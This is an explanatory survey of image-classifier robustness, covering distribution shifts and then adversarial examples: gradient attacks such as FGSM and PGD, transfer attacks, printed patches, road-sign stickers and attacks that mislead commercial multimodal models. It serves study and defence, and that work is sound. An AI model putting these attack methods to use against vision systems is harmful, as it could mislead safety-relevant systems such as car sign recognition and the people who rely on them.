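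Gemini was the exception among the models. Its larger version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also scored 96.6 per cent on the turned objects, so the result was not limited to one Gemini model. The experiment cannot show why the Gemini models did better, because they differed from the others in many ways. It does show that a neural network can recognise turned objects. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores of GPT-4o and Claude do not measure how well their successors perform.

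The results for brief glances suggest that people do extra work to recognise a turned object. When they saw an image for 150 milliseconds, their accuracy did not fall on upright objects but dropped by about 10 points on turned ones. Earlier psychology experiments found that people take longer to name a sketch the further it is tilted from upright. The brain may need the time to gather more evidence, or to pass signals back and forth between visual areas. Eye movements and feedback from other parts of the brain probably come too late to explain the gain in accuracy between 40 and 150 milliseconds. An ordinary classifier performs the same number of steps for every picture, so it cannot spend longer on a difficult one.

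The viewing time people need to recognise a photograph can also measure how hard it is. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed people pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, in more than 200,000 trials. According to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023), both collections consisted mostly of pictures that people recognise quickly. Larger models improved considerably on these but less on pictures that people needed longer to recognise, so a high average score can hide slow progress on difficult images.

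### Noise, blur and bad weather

Noise, blur and fog can change a label even when the object and its pose stay the same. In a dark room, a sensor adds random errors to the pixel values. The edge filter has six weights of 1 or −1, so if the errors are typically about 40 levels, they change its total by about 40 × √6, or 98. A faint edge, where the right side is 20 levels brighter than the left, adds only 60, so the noise can easily hide it or produce a false one. Blur averages fine patterns away, which is a particular problem for networks like the standard ResNet-50 that depend heavily on small-scale patterns. Fog reduces contrast, which weakens every edge.

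The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It damages ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital faults, each at five levels of severity. Scores from different papers are often not comparable; for instance, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used only the highest level.

Early classifiers were much worse than people at recognizing objects in altered pictures. Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, made 17 kinds of visual change to pictures of ten types of tool. None of the changes substantially impaired people, but almost all lowered the accuracy of nearly all six popular classifiers tested, often catastrophically. Training on altered pictures improved accuracy but did not eliminate the errors.

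Newer networks do far better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* reports an error score of 19.6 for its own network, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor and between 22.7 and 40.0 for the other recent models in the comparison. But noise and blur may no longer be new to such models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found similar pictures, so training on web images has probably included photographs with fog, blur and compression damage.

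They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, another covers it with stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern. One large vision transformer correctly sorted 99.8 per cent of undistorted pictures into 16 broad classes such as dog and boat. On distorted pictures it averaged about 57 per cent across the six types, ranging from 24.6 per cent for stickers to 88.2 per cent for the chessboard. After training on the same distortions it averaged about 88 per cent, so the distorted pictures still contained most of the information it needed.

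The distorted pictures were hard for people too. Li and colleagues tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models were far more accurate than the best people on pictures with stickers, overlaid shapes or the chessboard pattern, and about as accurate on the other three types. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. The comparison uses the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people for each condition, so it doesn't show that any one model beats people at everything. Whether people or networks do better depends on the type of shift. With enough time, people easily beat most networks on turned objects, but the best networks beat people on some kinds of artificial clutter.

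### When the picture moves by a pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving or rescaling an image slightly can drastically change a network's prediction. A shift of one or two pixels can be enough, even though it is hardly visible and convolution seems well suited to handle it. The cause is aliasing inside the network, the same problem that arises when a program shrinks a photograph by skipping pixels.

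The trouble starts when the network shrinks the grid, for example by max pooling. In the rows below, a feature covers two neighbouring positions, and pooling keeps the largest value in each block of two:

```
original:   0 0 | 9 9 | 0 0    ->   0  9  0    average 3
shifted:    0 0 | 0 9 | 9 0    ->   0  9  9    average 6
```

The two rows contain the same pattern in different places before pooling, but afterwards the feature is twice as strong in one as in the other. Averaging over all positions at the end of the network cannot undo this difference, which affects the logits.

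By the sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, a grid can record a pattern faithfully only if it has more than two samples for each repetition of the finest detail. Azulay and Weiss point out that convolutional networks shrink their feature maps without following this rule. ResNet-50 shrinks its grid by a total factor of 32, so, apart from effects at the borders, only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels is certain to move the final features without altering them. Vision transformers have a similar problem at the start, because a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every 16-by-16 patch.

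Engineers often shift the training images at random so that the network learns to ignore small movements. Azulay and Weiss found that this works only for images very similar to typical training images. If people usually photograph dogs in the centre of the frame, the network may learn to ignore a small shift there but still be sensitive to the same shift near the edge.

### Does accuracy on old images predict accuracy on new ones?

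For ImageNetV2, the answer is largely yes. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relation between a model's two scores, in per cent:

accuracy on new images = 1.11 × accuracy on old images − 20.2

ResNet-152 scored 78.3 per cent on the old images. The line predicts 66.7 per cent for it on the new ones, and it scored 67.0. This pattern makes sense if the new set is just somewhat harder and the same skills are useful for both. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported similar trends for many models and many kinds of shift. They also found exceptions, including some artificial distortions of small images and a collection of tissue samples from different hospitals.

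A model can also score above the line. Extended to today's higher accuracies, the line predicts 77.9 per cent on ImageNetV2 for DINOv3 and 74.6 per cent for Perception Encoder. They scored 3.5 and 5.6 points higher, respectively. Researchers treat this excess as a better sign of robustness than the raw score, because it separates tolerance of new conditions from general improvement.

The relation is much weaker for larger changes. *DINOv3* reports the following scores for linear probes trained on ImageNet. Perception Encoder's ObjectNet score here is therefore not comparable with the 88.2 per cent above, which the model reached by matching images to captions.

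| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

DINOv3 is 0.4 points ahead of AM-RADIOv2.5 on ImageNet but 10.6 points ahead on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on ImageNet, but its error score on damaged images is about 1.5 times as high. The table shows that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to which of today's best models will handle odd positions or noise well. These models have nearly equal ImageNet scores, so the table can't show whether a broad trend exists across weak and strong models.

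A straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones fails most clearly when the shift removes a cue that only some models use. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on cows in pastures when only one relies on the grass, but that one will be less accurate on cows at the beach.

### Why do models trained on the web do better?

CLIP and later models trained on web images lose less accuracy under most of these shifts than classifiers trained only on ImageNet, possibly because web images are more varied. If mugs appear in kitchens, on desks, in drawings and in catalogue photographs, a feature of the mug itself lowers the training loss more than a feature that works in only one of these settings. Alex Fang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this diversity was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that learning from captions instead of labels contributed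 little.

Another explanation is that the tests have become easier for these models because the training set already contains similar pictures. A model that has learned from thousands of sketches of dogs isn't generalising to a new style when it labels another sketch. If so, the models would still fail in conditions that are rare on the web.

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing images from CLIP's training data. In their first study, they removed the images most similar to the test images, until the rest were no closer to them than ImageNet's training set is. The retrained model lost accuracy on some tests but remained fairly robust overall, so close matches could not fully explain its robustness. In a later study, they filtered by style, for example keeping only natural photographs, and the model lost a significant part of its accuracy on drawings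 and other artistic pictures. A model apparently benefits greatly from training on the same general kind of image as the test images, even without near-copies of them.

Li and colleagues' results with new distortions fit this account. Some models did well on images that were probably unlike any in their training data, so training on the web does bring some general robustness. But training on the distortions themselves raised the vision transformer's score from 57 to 88 per cent, so direct exposure still adds a lot. Diversity and resemblance are also hard to separate in principle, because a more varied training set is more likely to contain something similar to any given test image.

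### Conditions that are still difficult

Even large models trained on web data are less accurate when an object appears with things it rarely appears with. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated how often pairs of objects occur together in a large collection of photographs. A toaster often appears with a microwave, seldom with a car and never with a giraffe. They then compared models' scores for the same kinds of object in common and uncommon combinations. All five families of models scored lower on the uncommon combinations, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models, but more training data didn't narrow it. Photographs of uncommon combinations may also be harder in other ways, so the team generated 5,523 artificial scenes with controlled combinations, and found gaps in those too.

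Many models still handle changes of viewpoint poorly when the task goes beyond naming one object. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether 14 freely downloadable multimodal models could recognise a place from a new angle. When the viewpoint turned by 45 degrees or more, none scored above 31 per cent, and guessing would score about 25 per cent. Larger models were better at recognising the scene from the original angle, but not once the view had turned.

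The leading commercial models are considerably stronger on visual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) used 24 kinds, including jigsaws, folding and three-dimensional views, each in a standard and an out-of-distribution version. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6 per cent on the standard puzzles and 80.6 on the out-of-distribution ones, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6 and 73.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3 and 48.7. The models had no special training on either version, so the lower scores may only mean that the second version is harder. None of the puzzles tests how well a model names everyday objects.

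Users of these systems may find it hard to guess which conditions will cause errors. In the experiment with tools, Mueller and colleagues found that the errors people expected from the classifiers were closer to human errors than to the ones the classifiers made. People mostly confused tools with similar functions, while a classifier could fail on a picture that looked clear to them.

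## How can a change too small to notice alter the label?

Unlike fog, odd poses and the other distribution shifts in the previous section, some changes to an image are chosen deliberately to make a classifier give the wrong label. For ordinary classifiers, these changes can be too small to see. The altered image is called an adversarial example if the model mislabels it but people still see the original object. Researchers first made adversarial examples as image files, later made them as printed objects and road signs, and now also use them to mislead commercial multimodal models.

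### The discovery

Researchers used to assume that a classifier that labels a photograph correctly will give the same label to any image almost identical to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption is wrong. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f return l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

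The bars stand for Euclidean length, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range, here 0 to 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a standard optimisation program to find a good approximation. It succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled a set of pictures correctly before they were altered and labelled them all "ostrich" afterwards. The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 of the full range, or 1.7 levels out of 255.

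Random changes too small to notice have almost no effect on the label. In a test on pictures of handwritten digits, changes chosen to cause errors reduced a network's accuracy to zero, though they were typically only 6 per cent of the full range of pixel values. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly.

Most researchers now fix the size of the change in advance and look for the most harmful one within that limit. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value:

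|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

With a budget of 4/255, a value of 200 can become anything from 196 to 204. The budget only roughly indicates how visible a change will be. Raising every value by four levels makes a picture very slightly brighter, but an irregular pattern of the same strength may show as faint grain in a clear sky. Budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 are also common, and changes at 16/255 are easier to see.

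### How small changes add up

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which computes its logits directly from the pixel values, without an embedding. Suppose it has to label a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as "cat" or "dog". The image has 150,528 pixel values, and the two labels' weights for each value differ by 0.001. The "cat" weight is larger for some values, and the "dog" weight is larger for others.

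Changing one value by 4/255 moves the difference between the two logits by about 0.000016, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise each value where the "dog" weight is larger and lower it where the "cat" weight is larger. Every change then counts towards "dog":

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

If "cat" was ahead by 1.5 before the change, its probability was 0.82. After the change, "dog" is ahead by 0.86, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.30.

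If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel. The total is typically the square root of the number of changes multiplied by the size of each:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

The typical effect of random noise is 388 times smaller than the effect of the chosen directions. It would have to be about 250 times larger to overcome the lead of 1.5, so nobody would find the harmful change by trying random ones. A classifier can therefore perform well on noisy images and still fail on an image with much smaller changes.

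Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the chosen change, which alters each input by at most ε, moves a score by ε × m × n. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while ε stays the same. In a 32 by 32 colour image with weight differences of 0.001, the difference between the logits would move by only about 0.05.

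A linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent on altered ones. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. A change that large is easily visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel in the originals is either ink or blank paper. The next section considers whether the same arithmetic explains the errors of deep networks.

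### Using the gradient to find the change

In a deep network, a pixel value has no single weight that shows which way to change it. Backpropagation can supply the direction instead. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel value changed. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

L(x, y) is the loss for image x with its correct label y, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. Suppose a pixel has the values 200, 40 and 30, with gradients 0.30, −0.02 and 0.07. With a budget of 4/255, the new values are 204, 36 and 34. The second value changes as much as the first even though its gradient is far smaller, because the budget limits each value separately and changing one less would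 not let another change more.

The method needs about as much computation as one training step on a single image. In the paper's best-known example, the convolutional network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after each pixel value had changed by about one level out of 255. Networks often assign high probabilities to the wrong labels. One network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent, so rejecting low-probability answers would have caught few of the errors.

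A single step has a weakness. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the original image, and by the time every value has moved by the full budget, the best direction may be different. Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a standard test in 2017, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value. If a value starts at 200, the budget is four levels, and a step takes it to 205, the projection sets it to 204. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

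The extra steps make an attack much more effective. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark of attacks that altered 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. A single step made ResNet-50 mislabel 49.2 per cent of them, while ten smaller steps, starting from the original image, made it mislabel 99.6 per cent. A network's accuracy under attack therefore depends on how thorough the attack is, and an adversarial example may exist within the budget even if an attack fails to find one.

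### Choosing the wrong label

The two formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. That can be a minor error, such as the wrong breed of dog. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, target))

Making a system label a mug "ostrich" is usually harder than making it give any wrong label, because only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as a success. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers state which kind of attack they used and how large a change to the image they allowed.

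### Attacking a model from outside

An attack that computes the gradient directly requires full access to the network, including its weights, and is called a white-box attack. The companies that sell the best-known models keep the weights secret, so outsiders have to use black-box attacks, which rely on the model's outputs. If the service returns its scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, measuring how the score changes, and repeating this for every other pixel value. This takes more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient, though practical methods need far fewer. Other methods use only the final label.

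An attacker can also make an altered image without querying the service at all, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. The attacker makes the image using full access to a different model, the surrogate, and then gives it to the model under attack. Szegedy and colleagues reported this kind of transfer in 2013. Of the altered digits they made for one small network, 20.3 per cent also misled a second network with fewer units, and 6.6 per cent of those made for the second misled the first. Random noise stronger than these changes caused no errors in either network. Some examples also misled networks trained on entirely separate images.

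The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much transfer depends on the method and the models. They made every altered image with ResNet-50, then tested the images on other networks. The table shows the percentage of images each network mislabelled. GRA is a later method designed for transfer.

| Network | One step | Ten steps | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
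| VGG-16, an older convolutional network | 54.6 | 36.5 | 84.6 |
| Inception-v3, another convolutional network | 32.8 | 17.7 | 81.9 |
| Vision transformer | 11.9 | 7.5 | 46.3 |

The ten-step attack makes ResNet-50 mislabel nearly every photograph but works less well on other networks than the single-step attack, apparently because it fits the changes too closely to ResNet-50. The vision transformer's error rates are low, but the last column shows that much of this apparent protection came from the choice of attack rather than from the network's design. All the figures include every wrong label, so they may cover a few photographs that a network would have mislabelled without an attack.

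Changes that transfer between models can be used for protection as well as attack. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) lists protective uses such as making CAPTCHA puzzles harder for AI agents, shielding faces in photographs from recognition and discouraging companies from training on images without permission. Someone who protects a photograph seldom knows which model will process it, so the change has to work on models it wasn't designed for.

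### From image files to solid objects

All these attacks alter the array directly. Misleading a camera requires altering the object, and a pattern too faint to see will usually not survive being photographed. In the linear example, the score moved by 2.36 because every change lined up with the right weight. If the camera shifts by one pixel, each change lines up with a neighbouring weight instead, and if the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect falls to about 0.006, the same as for random noise.

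*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes further obstacles. A camera may not record very small differences in colour, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. An attacker can put something on a road sign but cannot control the trees behind it.

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether such attacks could work. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues first demonstrated one in 2016, using printed images that misled a classifier when photographed. Jiajun Lu and colleagues replied in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic conditions, and other groups soon produced more robust ones. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, so that the attacker need not touch the object.

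The main advance was to allow for the changing conditions while searching for the pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method Expectation Over Transformation. Its main term is an average:

maximise E_t [ log p(target | t(x′)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light or camera noise, and E_t is the average over many of them. A second term penalises visible differences from the original. At each step the program simulates a batch of random views and changes the pattern in the direction that most improves the average result, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores badly.

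For solid objects, the program searched for a colour pattern to cover the surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to produce the label "rifle" and a baseball with one meant to produce "espresso", both labels chosen at random. They then photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints and gave the photographs to Inception-v3.

| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
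|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 had correctly labelled every photograph of the same objects in their ordinary colours. The attack was therefore very effective, but it required full access to the classifier and control of the object's whole surface. It also needed larger changes than the researchers' attack on flat images, about 100 times larger for simulated solid objects by their measure of colour difference. The turtle still looks like a turtle, but its colouring is visibly different.

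### Patches in plain sight

An attacker who doesn't mind the change being noticed can drop the limit on how much each pixel changes and instead restrict the change to a small area. Jiawei Su and colleagues found that altering a single pixel could change the labels of most of the 32-by-32-pixel images they tested.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a colourful round sticker that works in almost any scene. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent probability. With the sticker beside the banana, VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99 per cent probability. They designed the sticker by averaging over different pictures, positions, sizes and angles, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over views, so an attacker can print it without knowing where someone will place it.

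A patch works partly because a classifier must return one label for the whole picture. ResNet-50 averages its final features over 49 positions. Suppose a banana covers 20 positions and each adds 6 to the total for "banana", while a patch covers four positions and each adds 50 to the total for "toaster". After averaging, the banana adds about 2.4 to the "banana" logit and the patch adds about 4.1 to the "toaster" logit. A photograph of a real toaster covering the same four positions might add only 6 at each, or about 0.5 after averaging. This fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that their patches worked far better than pasted pictures of a toaster.

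The patch was much less effective on a model the researchers had no access to. In a phone app from another company, it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which may have contributed.

Vision transformers are also vulnerable to patches. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) trained four transformers to decide whether a picture contained a person, then made a patch for each using a method first developed for convolutional networks. With the patches in place, the transformers missed between 40.04 and 99.97 per cent of the people. Two of the models had the same design, and the one pre-trained on more images missed 40.04 per cent, while the other missed 66.40 per cent.

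These figures probably overstate the danger from a pattern on someone's clothes. The researchers inserted the patches into image files at random positions, covering 30 to 60 per cent of the picture. A patch that large can hide much of a person, so some errors may have had nothing to do with its pattern. The figures also count people whom a model would have missed even without a patch. For one of the four models, the paper gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures as 81.0 per cent in one place and 94.2 in another.

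### Stickers on road signs

Road signs are the best-known physical target because a wrong label could affect how a car drives. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. One classifier then labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. A second classifier mislabelled it in 80 per cent of the photographs and 87.5 per cent of the frames. The method also worked on a microwave oven, which Inception-v3 labelled "phone" when it had one sticker on it.

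However, the researchers had built both road-sign classifiers themselves, so they knew all the weights. Each classifier also received a picture already cropped to the sign. The software in a car must first find the sign in the whole scene, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not mislead two commonly used detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector.

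*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled the system in a commercial car under real driving conditions. The attack did not require access to the system's weights. This showed that such an attack was possible on one system, but not how many other cars were vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this question in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rented or borrowed four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States, and reproduced three published attacks meant to stop a system from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Each attack used two surrogate models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times.

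The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. Its overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between models in the original papers. In the other two combinations, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, the attack worked all three times. That car still recognised altered speed-limit signs, so success against one kind of sign did not reliably predict success against another.

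One possible reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and the car still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that it hides the sign throughout is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. Even if the probability of success at each moment is only 0.1, the probability of at least one success in ten is about 0.65. Successive views of a sign are similar, so the real probabilities will differ, but memory still makes it harder to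 hide a sign and easier to make the car detect a false one.

Memory cannot explain the whole result, though, because the one car that didn't remember signs also resisted every attack, and the car that failed did remember them. The cars' recognition software presumably differs in other ways that Wang and colleagues could not inspect. They drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and tested only attempts to hide signs. They estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car from five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

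Stickers can still easily mislead networks outside commercial cars. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars over about 19 per cent of a 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four networks with ordinary training, two of them transformers, classified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases. The test used only four photographs, all taken from less than five metres away.

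### How well do attacks work on current multimodal models?

A multimodal model answers in words, so a targeted attack has to make it describe a different scene. In the largest recent test, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*One Attack to Fool Them All*, 2026) misled ten commercial models in 77.1 per cent of attempts on average, without access to their weights. Four of the models were American (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6) and six were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, GLM-4.6V, MiniMax M3, Step 3.7 and MiMo V2.5). Success rates ranged from 62.3 per cent for MiMo to 85.7 per cent for Grok.

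These rates apply to a budget of 16/255. On six of the models, the average success rate was 81.4 per cent at that budget, 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. So an attacker who halves the budget to make the change less visible will fail about half the time.

The rates also depend on how the researchers defined success. They counted an attempt as successful if another language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered image and the target image above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A description that mixed the two scenes might pass. A second test avoids this problem by asking ordinary questions about the original pictures. The average accuracy of six models fell from 60.7 per cent on unaltered pictures to 16.1 per cent on altered ones, so the models had lost much of the information people could still see.

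Letting a model reason longer before answering did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time without reasoning and 70 per cent of the time with a high level of reasoning. This makes sense if the image encoder has already replaced the evidence for the original object with evidence for another.

Here too, the results depend heavily on the choice of attack. An attack published in 2025 misled the same ten models in only 2.1 per cent of attempts, while the best of the earlier attacks reached 65.5 per cent. Testing with the weakest attack alone would have made these models look almost immune.

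Attacks are still improving. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe another one in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It consistently outperformed the earlier attacks they compared it with, on both freely downloadable and commercial models.

Altered images can also mislead models in ordinary chat services. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received an altered picture through their websites. In one, all three described a panda as a dog. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they show that altered images can still mislead the models after whatever preparation the websites apply, but not how often this happens. The tests described here also do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so it is still unknown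 how easily the newest models can be misled.

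## Why do small changes have such large effects?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why changing each pixel value by only a few levels can alter a label. The explanations concern how many small effects add up, the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, the patterns in photographs, and how networks store features. They also differ on why an image made to mislead one network often misleads another.

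### Many small effects add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes have large effects because deep networks are too close to linear. Many researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong labels scattered between the training images. In the earlier linear classifier for cats and dogs, many negligible changes added up to a large one. Deep networks also consist mostly of weighted sums, and ReLU leaves every positive total unchanged. Engineers prefer such nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train.

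Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea by moving an image of a handwritten 4 step by step in the direction of the attack and recording the logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of distances, which would not happen if the errors lay in small pockets. They also tried a much less linear model, an RBF network, which responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern. It still mislabelled 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly.

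A ReLU network is exactly linear only within pieces of its input space, and the slope can change wherever a unit switches on or off. A strict version of the linear explanation requires an image and its altered copy to lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the path towards the altered copy crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. A looser version could still hold, because neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes. But a single step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier with two labels, whereas ten steps misled ResNet-50 about twice as often as one in the benchmark described in the previous section, so the changes in slope clearly matter too. The linear explanation also does not explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns.

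### Most images may be close to an error

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and altering the image moves the point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyze exactly. A network had to tell which of two hollow spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a small network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

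To see how errors can be so rare and yet so close, suppose a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the inner sphere. The errors are as far as possible from the other points if they form a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional ball of radius 1, the average distance to such a cap is about 1.2. In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all the surface therefore lies close to the equator, and a cap has to reach almost that far down to contain 1 per cent of it:

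average distance ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n = 2.33 / √500 ≈ 0.10

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer on average, whatever the network's design. So in this task, a network can keep its errors distant only by making far fewer of them.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to arrays of pixel values, and even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Their result applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible arrays. For a random image from that class, the probability that it is already mislabelled, or that a change of Euclidean length ε can make it so, is at least

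1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and U is the highest density of the class's images, relative to images spread evenly over all possible arrays. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is at least 0.993. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 averages about two thirds of a level per pixel value.

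The formula's guarantee depends on U, however. U is 1 for television static, in which every pixel value is random. If a class filled the middle 99 per cent of each value's range, U would be about 10⁶⁵⁷, and the formula would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 14 levels per value. Real photographs are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that the number of dimensions was the main cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Classifiers with ordinary training were easier to mislead on the enlarged digits, but the researchers proved that enlarging images this way does not change how robust the best possible classifier could be. They also found that CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than digits of 56 by 56 pixels, although both contain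 almost the same number of values. This is apparently because the photographs are more varied.

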